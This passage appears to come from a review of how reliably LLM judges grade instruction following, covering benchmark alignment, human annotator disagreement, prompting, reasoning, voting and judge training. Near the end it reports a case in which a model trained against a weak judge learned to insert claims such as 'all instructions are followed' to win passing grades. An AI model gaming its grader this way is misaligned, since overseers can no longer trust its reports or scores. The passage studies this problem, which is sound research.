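Each request has an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions are worded more vaguely but keep the same reference plan, so difficulty here means that the request is less clear, not that it has more requirements. Alignment fell at each step up in difficulty for all 30 combinations of a judge and a plan-writing model, both with and without the reference.

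Much of this pattern comes from the plans, although it resembles the effect of difficulty in the other tests. Verma and colleagues expect 50% alignment from a judge whose scores are unrelated to the program's. A judge that always gave full marks would do far better, because its alignment would equal the plans' average score. The table compares that hypothetical judge with two real ones, averaged over the five models.

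| Request | Full marks every time | GPT-5.4 without the reference | QwQ-32B with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.9% | 91.0% | 92.3% |
| Medium | 84.6% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Hard | 75.5% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

From easy to hard, GPT-5.4's alignment fell by about 11 points and the full-marks judge's fell by more than 13, so GPT-5.4's lead grew from two points to four. The plans got worse as the requests got vaguer, and a judge that tends to give full marks loses alignment when plans contain more mistakes. The results don't show that vague requests make judges worse at telling a good plan from a bad one.

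The same comparison changes the meaning of another finding. Verma and colleagues report that without the reference, all six judges converge on 77% to 82% alignment for hard requests. The paper describes this as a ceiling that a more capable judge can't overcome, but its detailed results vary more widely, mostly with the quality of the plans.

| Model that wrote the plans | Full marks every time | Six judges, hard requests, no reference |
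|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |

The two columns may average the requests slightly differently, so a gap of about a point means little. On the plans by Llama 3.3 70B, which were the most accurate, no judge did noticeably better than it would have by giving full marks every time. On the plans by GPT-5.4 and SmolLM3-3B, which contained more mistakes, the best judge beat that baseline by about eight points. Raw alignment therefore makes the best plans look easiest to grade, even though the judges' verdicts on them were the least informative. This fits the finding that stronger responses are harder to grade, although the plans by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the five models, were not among the most accurate.

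Some of the leniency came from the prompt, which made full marks the default when there was no reference. Changing the default to 0.5 raised average alignment on hard requests by 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 for SmolLM3-3B, but by one point or less for the other three models.

Seeing the reference doesn't always prevent leniency. In one published case, a user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, then a safe storage temperature, then the shelf life at that temperature. The plan leaves out the third step, and the program gives it 0.67 for order. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 1 with the reference and 0.5 without it, though the lower score penalized a repeated call, not the missing step. Verma and colleagues chose this case to show how a reference can mislead a judge, and it isn't typical of Gemini's errors. On easy requests to Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini's alignment with the reference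 was 90.5%, while giving every plan full marks would have achieved 96.1%. A judge can fall below 96.1% only by taking marks away from good plans, so on these plans the reference made Gemini too strict more often than too lenient.

The program also makes mistakes. In another published example, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual. The reference plan checks the time of the purchase, then the amount, then combines the results. Llama 3.3 70B checked the amount first. The order of these two checks doesn't affect the result, but the program gave Llama only a third of the marks for order, while QwQ-32B gave it full marks.

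Such cases seem to be rare. One person reviewed the program's scores on 120 hard requests and agreed with 97.5% of the scores for order. Agreement was lowest on input names, at 82.5%, mostly because the program penalized extra inputs that the tools would have accepted.

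## How often do people agree on the hard cases?

When two people independently graded the same requirement in IF-RewardBench, they disagreed about one time in eight. Some of these disagreements were probably slips that a second look would correct. Others would remain because the requirement doesn't specify exactly what counts as meeting it. In those cases, a judge that disagrees with the human label isn't necessarily wrong.

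### Hard to check or open to interpretation

Whether a response follows a 300-word limit or a ban on the letter "e" has a right answer, even if counting words by eye is tedious. If two people disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake that a careful recheck will reveal.

It is harder to judge whether a response meets RubricEval's requirement to answer in the persona of a painfully shy 11-year-old girl. Pan and colleagues publish the requirement without a response, so suppose one opens with "um, hi", apologizes twice and then gives four clear paragraphs about volcanoes. One reader passes it because of the hesitant opening. Another fails it because a painfully shy child wouldn't write four paragraphs to a stranger. The readers agree on every fact about the text but disagree about how much shyness is enough, which the requirement doesn't specify. Pan and colleagues say that correctness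 isn't always clearly defined for personas.

Whether a requirement is open also depends on the response. A reply in the voice of a confident professor fails the shy persona requirement under any interpretation. Even a word limit becomes open if the response is right at the limit and contains a hyphenated word that could count as one word or two.

People are also forced to choose between "met" and "violated" even when they would accept either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of this forced choice from lapses of attention and real differences in interpretation. Suppose 100 people grade the volcano response. Ten think only "met" is defensible, 30 think only "violated" is, and 60 would accept either. If those 60 give the benefit of the doubt, 70 people mark the requirement as met. If they are strict,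 90 mark it as violated. The majority label changes although nobody has changed their mind about the response, and a judge that resolves such cases the other way is marked wrong.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking people for every answer they consider reasonable. They tested this with five commercial models judging the toxicity of online comments. The judge chosen using the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen using theirs. People probably disagree more about toxicity than about most items on a checklist, so the gap may be smaller for instruction following.

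### What the agreement figures measure

The kappas for the three main test sets with human checks look similar but measure different things. MCJudgeBench uses Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters, and the other two use Cohen's.

| Test set | What the figure compares | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| IF-RewardBench, first labelling | Annotators grading independently | 0.67 |
| IF-RewardBench, later review | Annotators checking existing verdicts | 0.87 |
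| MCJudgeBench | Three annotators on a tenth of the instructions | 0.877 |
| RubricEval | Two annotators' joint verdict and the models' label | 0.702 |

The kappa of 0.67 is the best guide to how often two people agree when they grade without help. If both marked about three quarters of the requirements as met, they would agree 62% of the time by chance, so this kappa corresponds to about 87.5% raw agreement. By the same conversion, a kappa of 0.87 corresponds to 95%, the raw agreement that Wen and colleagues report for the later review. By then the team had settled its disagreements, and the reviewers were checking existing verdicts. People are more likely to accept a reasonable verdict than to reach the same one independently.

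The agreement figures for MCJudgeBench come from only a tenth of its instructions. That is about 14 instructions with roughly 65 requirements, of which only about ten would have a label other than "yes". Lee and colleagues report kappas of 0.81, 0.89 and 0.93 for the three pairs of annotators, which would correspond to about three, two and one disagreements. The annotators agreed well on this sample, but one more difficult requirement about persona or tone could have lowered the kappas noticeably.

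There is no direct figure for how often people agree on HARD, because Pan and colleagues don't report how often their two annotators agreed before discussing their differences. RubricEval's 0.702 does not measure agreement between people.

The nearest evidence comes from *ShellBench* (2026) and *CulturalRiddles* (2026). ShellBench tests AI agents on everyday tasks and keeps every requirement narrow. Annotators reached a consensus on 278 of 290 sampled verdicts, or 96%. In CulturalRiddles, a set of riddles from different cultures, two people disagreed about whether an answer was right 27% of the time when two LLM judges disagreed, and about 3% of the time when the judges agreed.

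Disagreement between judges therefore points to items that people find hard. But the people agreed with each other on the other 73% of the items that split the judges, so one judge was wrong by a standard that both people shared. Riddles usually have an intended answer, so real disputes could be more common among requirements about persona or tone.

### What happens when a test drops its disputes

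All three test sets exclude contentious material. Wen and colleagues dropped ambiguous instructions and kept 71.2% of about 12,800 preferences. Lee and colleagues excluded types of task that tend to depend on culturally specific personas. RubricEval leaves out items on which o3 and DeepSeek-R1 disagreed.

A wrong or arbitrary label penalizes good judges. Pan and colleagues compared two ways of labelling disputed items against human labels. A majority vote of the four base judges matched the human label 69.5% of the time. When o3 and R1 agreed on a verdict, it matched 85.4% of the time. Part of that gain comes from the explanations that o3 and R1 read, and part comes from dropping the items on which they disagreed. The published figures don't separate the two.

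The cases in the human-labelled set were also more clear-cut than real disputes. Half of the 506 items are responses that GPT-4.1 had edited just enough to reverse the verdict, and annotators kept only the edits that clearly did so. People are likely to disagree less about a response edited to break a requirement than about one that partly meets it by accident.

Dropping disputed requirements from a test can raise a judge's score. Suppose people agree on 875 of 1,000 requirements and split on 125, as the first labelling of IF-RewardBench would suggest. Suppose also that a judge is right on 92% of the agreed requirements and matches any one person half the time on the rest. The judge scores 92% if the test drops the disputes, but 86.8% if the test keeps them and uses one person's verdict as the label.

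Both numbers are correct, but the 92% measures the judge's accuracy on requirements that have an agreed answer, while the 86.8% measures how often a user who checked the judge's work would agree with it. A developer who deploys the judge gets verdicts on all 1,000 requirements and can't tell from the 92% how far to trust the verdicts on the 125 without an agreed answer.

Excluding verdicts without consensus changes a judge's score little when the requirements leave little to dispute. ShellBench counts only the 278 consensus verdicts, and its judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, matched 250 of them, or 89.9%. Including the 12 excluded verdicts would put its score between 86.2%, if all of them went against the judge, and 90.3%, if all went in its favor. A test with many requirements about persona and tone would lose many more items, and the requirements that remained would lean towards counts, formats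 and required content.

### When the requirements don't determine a winner

Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, argue that the problem extends beyond individual requirements to whole tasks. They call a task ill-defined if its goals or success criteria are too ambiguous or subjective for a fixed standard to determine success, and they give complex instruction following as a main example. Several quite different responses may be acceptable, and whether one succeeds may depend on the reader.

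Zhou and Shbita's evidence about instruction following mostly concerns unstable scores. On ComplexBench, grading the same responses again with the same judge changed the score by up to 2%, and switching between the English and Chinese versions of the test changed it by 2% to 4%. These results show that the measurement is noisy. They don't show that the questions lack right answers, because a judge can also give different answers to a question that has one. "Ill-defined" is also too broad a label for instruction following, since a typical checklist mixes word counts with matters of tone. Zhou and Shbita themselves recommend using code to check what it can and asking judges narrow questions about the rest.

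In their second, stronger example, models had to turn written descriptions into diagrams, and judges scored each diagram on several criteria, including logic and completeness. Better prompts raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for logic from 67.7 to 80.6, but its combined score, which weighted every criterion equally, fell. With enough extra weight on logic, the combined score would have risen.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) study this problem directly in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. In their example, a user asks how to get to campus. Response A says to walk or take the bus, and mentions cost. Response B recommends one option in a few words.

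| Requirement | A | B | Weights favoring A | Weights favoring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Met | Violated | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Met | Violated | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Violated | Met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Violated | Met | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with the first set of weights, and B wins by the same margin with the other. Each of the eight verdicts is easy to check, but the checklist doesn't determine which response is better. If a judge and a person both prefer A, a test of judges counts the judge's answer as correct. Their agreement shows that they have similar priorities, but not whether the judge applied the checklist correctly.

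IF-RewardBench avoids this problem by recording no preference when the results conflict. Pan, Xia and colleagues tested whether judges would follow the same rule. They gave six open models, with reasoning turned off, the exact results on five criteria for each pair and told them not to choose a winner when the results conflicted. The models made no mistakes on pairs with a clear winner or a tie, but on 1,345 pairs with conflicting results, they chose a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Whenever a model chose the same response regardless of the order in which the two were shown, it chose the one that won on more criteria, although the prompt had banned majority voting. With reasoning turned on, models in a related test broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgments.

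Reasoning helps a judge follow a written rule, but it can't make up for a missing one. GPT-6.1 Sol read 200 pairs of responses with conflicting results, each in both orders. With a rule for trade-offs in its prompt, it never chose a winner. Without one, it chose a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. The output format also changed with the rule, which may explain some of the difference.

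Choosing a winner in such a case can be reasonable, because people often have predictable priorities. The paper also analyzes HUMAINE, a dataset in which people rated pairs of responses on four criteria and then chose an overall winner. When one response was better on three criteria and the other was better on the fourth, people who had a preference chose the first response 96% of the time. A judge that chose the other response would disagree with nearly all of them.

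### Physicians grading medical answers

Medicine offers a much larger record of expert disagreement. HealthBench contains conversations in which models give health advice, and physicians mark whether each response meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one response with one criterion, and usually two physicians graded it.

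The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since they marked 77% of the criteria as met, this corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4, well below the 0.67 in IF-RewardBench. Part of the gap is probably because HealthBench applies 34 general criteria to thousands of conversations, whereas IF-RewardBench uses checklists specific to each instruction.

Differences in how strict physicians are explain little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria account for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to the individual case. This remainder includes both disagreement about the same response and differences in whether responses meet a criterion. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variation within a case is half the rate at which two graders disagree. Here it is about 0.11 out of a total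 variation of 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 60% of the total.

The most useful finding is about what causes disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

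Physicians didn't disagree more when the medicine was unsettled, presumably because they could still agree that a response handled the uncertainty well. Missing information more than doubled the odds that they disagreed, which supports the view that much disagreement comes from an underspecified task and that a clearer task would reduce it. However, the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so it's also unclear how much of the rest comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently from one moment to the next.

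Disagreement on this scale limits how well a judge can score. If the label is one physician's verdict and two physicians would split on 22.5% of the cases, even an ideal judge would match the label only about 89% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.709 as a HealthBench grader mostly reflects this ceiling. GPT-4.1 did agree with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another. But a judge can reach that level of agreement and still be wrong on cases where every physician agrees. The analysis didn't separate GPT-4.1's errors on those cases from its errors on disputed ones, so some of the errors attributed to the ceiling may be ordinary mistakes.

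### Judge error or an unclear requirement?

The best evidence that judges make errors comes from cases where people agree. On IF-RewardBench, people who hadn't written the labels matched them better than any judge did, most clearly on style and personas. If those requirements had no settled answer, these people should have done about as badly as the judges.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* adds a smaller but cleaner example, using pairs that four people had compared on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. On 23 of the pairs, all four agreed that one response was better on some criteria and worse on others, so under the rule neither response should win. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the rule in its prompt, chose a winner in 16 of 45 valid attempts. Each time it chose a winner, it had applied the rule correctly to its own ratings, but those ratings differed from the ones all four people had given.

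The opposing view is that annotators often agree because they share instructions that the judge never sees. The annotators for IF-RewardBench all completed a tutorial and passed an exam, so they may have learned what counts as shy enough from that training rather than from the requirement.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, tested the effect of giving judges the annotators' full guideline. The judges rated replies by shopping chatbots, and the researchers compared these ratings with people's using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, where 0 is chance. On toxicity, the guideline raised alpha from −0.40 to 0.76 for Qwen 3.5 9B and from −0.54 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B.

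These gains are weaker evidence for an unstated policy than they seem, because some of them have a simpler cause. Llama had partly reversed the scale, and flipping its scores would have raised alpha to 0.39 without any guideline. It had misread the short instructions, which already defined all five levels. On bias and personalization, the guideline helped some models and hurt others.

Making a question more specific also raises agreement among people. In *CAPE* (2025), five annotators assessed 500 outputs. Their kappa was 0.42 when they judged whether a response gave good medical advice, and 0.73 when they judged whether it recommended only approved drugs and flagged reasons not to take them. But the narrower question measures something different, since advice can meet both conditions and still be bad. Higher agreement alone doesn't prove that a requirement is better. *Agreement Without Alignment*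 (Han and Kim, 2026) found that rewording disputed criteria for news summaries made model judges agree more with one another but not with people.

Even with a precise rule for combining ratings, one person's labels don't represent everyone's. For the larger set of comparisons with those same three criteria, Pan, Xia and colleagues predicted each person's overall preference by choosing the response that was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. With the person's own ratings, the prediction was wrong in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). With the average ratings of the other three people, it was wrong in 780 (28.8%). People may have adjusted their ratings to fit their overall choice, which would make the first error rate too low. Still, a judge that perfectly reproduced the average ratings would often disagree with the person whose choice became the label.

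Researchers could better separate the two explanations if test sets kept annotators' first, independent verdicts. When the annotators agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge has most likely made a mistake, or its prompt left out a convention the annotators share. When two annotators disagree, the judge's verdict matches one of them either way, so whether it counts as an error depends more on how the researchers settled the disagreement than on the judge.

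## Does changing the prompt, the reasoning or the training make a judge more accurate?

Changing how a judge works can make it much more accurate on average, but hard cases improve less. In RubricEval, GPT-4.1 did worst when it graded a whole checklist in one call without explaining its verdicts. When it graded one requirement per call and explained each verdict first, its balanced accuracy rose from 69.05% to 95.72% on EASY but only from 50.50% to 63.23% on HARD.

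### One requirement at a time, with reasoning

Pan and colleagues tested these two changes separately and together on a sample of RubricEval items, using GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen2.5-32B. Neither model has a built-in reasoning mode, so "reasoning" here means the prompt asks for an explanation before the verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Judge and items | Whole checklist, no reasoning | Whole checklist, reasoning | One by one, no reasoning | One by one, reasoning |
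|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EASY | 69.05% | 79.75% | 86.50% | 95.72% |
| GPT-4.1, HARD | 50.50% | 59.03% | 55.99% | 63.23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, EASY | 65.98% | 77.18% | 79.65% | 87.99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HARD | 48.96% | 57.61% | 51.01% | 62.80% |

With reasoning, splitting up the checklist raised GPT-4.1's score by 16 points on EASY but only 4 on HARD. Reasoning itself helped more evenly in one-by-one grading, raising GPT-4.1's score by 9 points on EASY and 7 on HARD, and Qwen2.5-32B's by 8 on EASY and 12 on HARD.

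The effect differs widely between types of instruction, which the averages don't show. The next table shows how many points each judge gained or lost by switching from grading the whole checklist at once to grading items one by one, with reasoning in both cases.

| Instruction type | GPT-4.1, EASY | GPT-4.1, HARD | Qwen2.5-32B, EASY | Qwen2.5-32B, HARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | +16.8 | +11.1 | +10.3 | +3.6 |
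| Compositional | +10.0 | −4.8 | +11.1 | +8.4 |
| Multi-turn | +33.0 | +14.7 | +20.9 | +14.8 |
| System | +4.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 | −6.1 |

Grading requirements one by one helped both judges most on conversations. Pan and colleagues write that this method works better for every instruction type and on both parts of the test, but both judges did better with the whole checklist on HARD items with a system prompt. Seeing the other requirements may help a judge interpret a long system prompt, although the experiment can't confirm this. GPT-4.1 also did worse with one-by-one grading on Compositional items, but that result is less informative because the other judge didn't do worse and one of the two labels is rare among those items.

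### How RubricEval's selection affects the comparison

GPT-4.1's results exaggerate the contrast between EASY and HARD because GPT-4.1 was one of the four base judges that sorted RubricEval's items. On EASY, the experiment compares a format in which GPT-4.1 had been right by definition with a format that had caused a disagreement.

On HARD, the selection works against one-by-one grading with reasoning, because these are the items that this format had failed to settle.

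Qwen2.5-32B had no part in sorting the items, so its results are a better guide. The two changes together raised its balanced accuracy by 22 points on EASY and by 14 points on HARD, to 62.80%. That is still far below the 83.04% that Gemini 3 Pro scored on the full HARD set with the same form of grading. A developer who cares about hard cases would probably gain more from using a stronger judge than from improving the procedure for a weak one.

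Even Qwen's results may overstate how much it helps to split an ordinary checklist into separate calls. RubricEval leaves out every requirement on which the base judges agreed when they graded the whole checklist at once, and a single call is most likely to be enough for those requirements.

### Other tests of grading several requirements together

In most tests on other data, combining requirements also made judges less accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), grading all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of the paper's two judges, Qwen2.5-3B, also marked more criteria as met at every position in the list, with the largest increases in the early and middle positions. The verdicts of the larger judge, gpt-oss-20b, changed much less.

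Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found a larger effect on InFoBench. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B answer the yes/no questions for 250 responses that three experts had already graded. Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's answers and the experts' was 0.464 when it answered each question in a separate call and 0.167 when it answered them all at once. For Llama, tau fell from 0.445 to 0.166. Both judges leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered the questions together. Their separate answers had a mix of "yes" and "no" closer to the experts'.

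One possible reason for the extra leniency is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the ratings on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites this effect as its reason for grading criteria separately. Pan and colleagues suggest instead that a judge with many requirements to check is more likely to overlook some. These experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

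The length of the material matters too. Peng and colleagues varied how many requirements a judge checked per call on a fifth of RuVerBench. On research reports, checking two to four requirements per call lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by one to three points. On coding tasks, whose records are about seven times as long, checking two to five lowered its score by 20 to 31 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.1 also lost more than 30 points on coding tasks at five requirements per call. Individual figures are noisy, though. Kimi lost 31.3 points on coding tasks with four requirements but only 19.7 with five, and Qwen3.5-27B gained slightly on the reports.

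These are all 2026 models, so newer judges still have the problem on long material. Showing the judge less text can also help, as Goldstein and colleagues found when they gave it only the relevant part of a document.

However, grading requirements one by one takes nearly five times as many calls on RubricEval's source instructions, and reasoning adds the text of every explanation to the output. Splitting the checklist helped least on AdvancedIF's system-prompt instructions, which also need the most extra calls because they average 9.81 requirements each.

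How judges grade also affects how much their scores differ. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 grade the same set of responses by a small model. When the judges graded the whole checklist at once without reasoning, the small model's score ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they graded items one by one with reasoning, the three scores fell between 62% and 74%. Closer agreement doesn't show which score is right, but it lowers the minimum possible error. With a 25-point gap, at least one score must be off by 12.5 points or more, and with a 12-point gap that minimum falls to six.

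### Does reasoning make verdicts more consistent?

A judge can give different verdicts when it grades the same response twice. Lee and colleagues measured this on MCJudgeBench by running each grading five times at temperature 1, which lets a model's output vary. The *inconsistency rate* is the share of requirements on which the verdict changed at least once in the five runs. They measured macro-F1 separately at temperature 0, which minimizes random variation.

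| Judge | Macro-F1, reasoning off | Macro-F1, reasoning on | Inconsistency, reasoning off | Inconsistency, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.592 | 0.616 | 9.49% | 14.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.637 | 5.72% | 5.21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.585 | 0.603 | 2.94% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.518 | 0.569 | 7.35% | 14.77% |

Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four judges but made three of them less consistent. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 changed its verdict on 96 of the 653 requirements, up from 62 without it. In the separate test of correctness, GPT-5.2 gave 22 more correct verdicts with reasoning than without.

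A judge can become more accurate and less consistent at the same time. Suppose a response narrowly misses a requirement. Without reasoning, the judge passes it in all five runs, which is consistent but wrong. With reasoning, the judge fails the response in three runs and passes it in two, so its verdicts vary but most are right. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes how judges resolve borderline requirements. Consistency alone is a poor goal, because a judge that always answers "yes" has an inconsistency rate of zero.

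The inconsistency rate also rises with the number of runs, since each run is another chance for the verdict to change. Pairs of GPT-5.2's runs with reasoning disagreed on an average of 7.41% of the requirements. If each unstable verdict varied between only two labels, about half of the unstable verdicts split 4–1 and the rest split 3–2.

Small changes to the prompt also affect verdicts. Lee and colleagues reordered the checklist, changed its formatting and rearranged the sections of the prompt, all at a temperature of 0. With reasoning on, these changes altered 8.6% of GPT-5.2's verdicts and 2.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. They altered 10.5% of Llama 3.2 3B's verdicts, or 27.6% counting outputs that the researchers' program couldn't read.

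### Asking the same judge several times

If a judge's verdicts vary, a developer can run it several times and use the most common verdict. Wen and colleagues tried this on IF-RewardBench with two open models, and also tried turning off the models' built-in reasoning. The table gives Kendall's tau for whole-checklist grading.

| Setting | GLM-4.6 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One run, reasoning off | 0.284 | 0.253 |
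| One run, reasoning on | 0.422 | 0.285 |
| Majority of 3 runs | 0.460 | 0.298 |
| Majority of 5 runs | 0.484 | 0.296 |
| Majority of 7 runs | 0.484 | 0.298 |
| Majority of 9 runs | 0.480 | 0.294 |

Turning off reasoning lowered GLM-4.6's tau by a third. Voting across several runs helped it less than reasoning did, and the gains stopped after five runs. Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing from voting. With five runs, GLM-4.6's tau was still well below the 0.572 that Gemini 3 Flash reached with one.

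The gain from voting levels off because voting removes only the mistakes that a judge makes in a minority of runs. If a judge is right about a requirement in 60% of independent runs, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. If it is right in only 40% of runs, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. With more runs, the vote settles on the verdict the judge gives most often, so its consistent mistakes remain. Different judges might not share those mistakes.

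Wen and colleagues' results don't show how voting affects accuracy on hard cases, because IF-RewardBench isn't divided into easy and hard parts. The arithmetic suggests that voting helps least where the judge is usually wrong. A judge scoring near 50% on RubricEval's HARD items would gain from voting only if, for each item it sometimes gets wrong, it tended to be right more than half the time.

Grading the whole checklist five times also takes about as many calls as grading each requirement separately, since instructions in IF-RewardBench have an average of 5.4 requirements. Wen and colleagues didn't compare the two methods, so it's unclear which works better for the same number of calls.

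Voting had a similar effect on a different task, checking whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) compared the balanced accuracy of single runs with that of a majority vote over three runs.

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of 3 | No random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
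| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The last column shows the results with the random variation in the judge's output turned off. This is the simplest way to get the same verdict every time, but it didn't make the verdicts more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it hurts performance, but that conclusion is too strong because none of the drops is larger than one standard deviation between runs.

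### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge's verdict can stay the same across repeated runs while its explanation changes. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested this on performance reviews and career vision statements. Four models wrote 320 of these documents from invented employee profiles. The same models then judged every document up to 90 times at temperature 0, writing a justification and a yes/no verdict for each requirement.

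On average, a judge repeated its verdict more than 99% of the time. These judges were much more consistent than those in MCJudgeBench, probably in large part because of the lower temperature. Shergadwala also compared justifications by grouping those that cited the same evidence and measuring the share of runs in the largest group. For word-count requirements, that share was 19% on the performance reviews and 30% on the career statements.

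A text has only one correct word count under a given counting rule, so the judge can't have cited the correct count more often than the count it cited most. It must therefore have cited a wrong count, or none, in at least four fifths of the runs on performance reviews.

The verdicts may still have been right, because the reviews had a limit of 200 words and counts of 185 and 192 both lead to a pass. But if the judge counted a 205-word review as 192 words, it would wrongly pass it. Shergadwala didn't compare the verdicts with correct labels, so the agreement of more than 99% measures consistency, not accuracy.

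For subjective requirements, the largest group contained between 35% and 83% of the runs. This is weaker evidence of a problem, because a statement can be "action-oriented" for several reasons. One run might cite the verb "transform" and another "lead", and both could be fair. The share was usually above 90% when the judge had to find a specific item in the text, such as an employee's skills.

### Adding examples to the prompt

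Earlier work on LLMBar showed that a few rules about exact compliance could improve a judge considerably. Huynh and colleagues instead added graded examples and tested the change on both instruction following and student essays. The results for the two tasks differ so much that averaging them would be misleading.

On InFoBench, adding examples to the judge's prompt had little measurable effect. When the judges gave each response a single score from 1 to 5, three examples raised GPT-4o's tau with the experts from 0.536 to 0.585 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.470 to 0.578, but neither gain was statistically significant. When the judges answered the yes/no questions in separate calls, examples changed GPT-4o's tau from 0.464 to 0.471 and Llama's from 0.445 to 0.426.

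When researchers added three graded essays and some context to an essay-grading prompt, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose significantly on all 13 criteria they tested. For word choice on one set of essays, tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama improved significantly on two criteria but got significantly worse on three. Because the revised prompt added the examples and context together, we can't tell from this experiment which of them helped.

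Huynh and colleagues point out that the essay examples answered the same writing task and used the same criteria as the essay being graded. The InFoBench examples came from other instructions, with different questions. Matching examples might help on InFoBench too, but someone would have to write and grade them for every instruction, which would cancel much of the saving from an automated judge.

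The InFoBench results also do not reliably show whether a single overall score works better than separate questions. GPT-4o's tau was 0.536 with the score and 0.464 with the questions, but the experts' yes/no answers produce many ties, while GPT-4o's answers entered the calculation as probabilities, which rarely tie exactly. If the researchers compared answers question by question and the experts answered "yes" 80% of the time, even a judge that rated every met requirement above every violation might reach a tau of only about 0.57.

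Better prompt wording also can't resolve cases that people disagree about. The judges agreed with the experts significantly more often when all three experts gave a response the same overall score than when their scores differed.

### Training a judge on expert verdicts

He, Li and colleagues (2025, *AdvancedIF*) trained Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, to grade the way human experts do. The experts had written a verdict and a short justification for every requirement on each checklist.

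The model first learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to reproduce the experts' written evaluations on about 5,000 prompts. Then, in reinforcement learning, it wrote its own evaluations on about 14,000 prompts and received a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. After training, the researchers compared its verdicts with held-out expert labels.

| Judge | F1 against held-out expert labels |
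|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, untrained on these labels | 0.723 |

Training made a weak judge about as good as o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model. That helps developers who need to run a judge in-house, but the trained model isn't better than a good general one. He and colleagues don't report what share of the requirements were met, so it's hard to tell how good an F1 of 0.728 is in absolute terms.

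Some of the gain may come from the model learning what these particular experts count as meeting a vague requirement, since the training and test labels came from the same annotation effort. This part of the gain is useful if users share the experts' standards, but it may not carry over to another team's labels.

He and colleagues give no separate result for hard requirements. The closest indication is o3-mini's 70.24% on RubricEval's HARD part, where about 60% of the items come from AdvancedIF. The trained model might score similarly there, but matching o3-mini on ordinary requirements doesn't guarantee that it would do so on disputed ones.

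When He and colleagues used the untrained judge to train a second model, that model learned to add sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into passing them. The trained judge was harder to fool, but the researchers support this with examples, not a measured rate.

They also trained a separate model to write checklists. Its F1 score, which measures how well its checklists matched experts' checklists, rose from 0.639 to 0.790. This score doesn't measure how accurately a judge applied the checklists.

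### Leaving some requirements to code

When a program can check a requirement, it is often best to use one instead of a judge. Shergadwala recommends code for word counts, exact phrases and the structure of JSON output, and judges for tone, reading comprehension and complicated grammar such as the active voice. IFEval already checks its requirements with code. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a later test set, IFBench, that extends this approach to a broader range of requirements.

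Many requirements need both. In one example from AdvancedIF, a user asks for recommendations for hikes in the Ozarks. The table shows how a developer could divide most of the checklist for this request.

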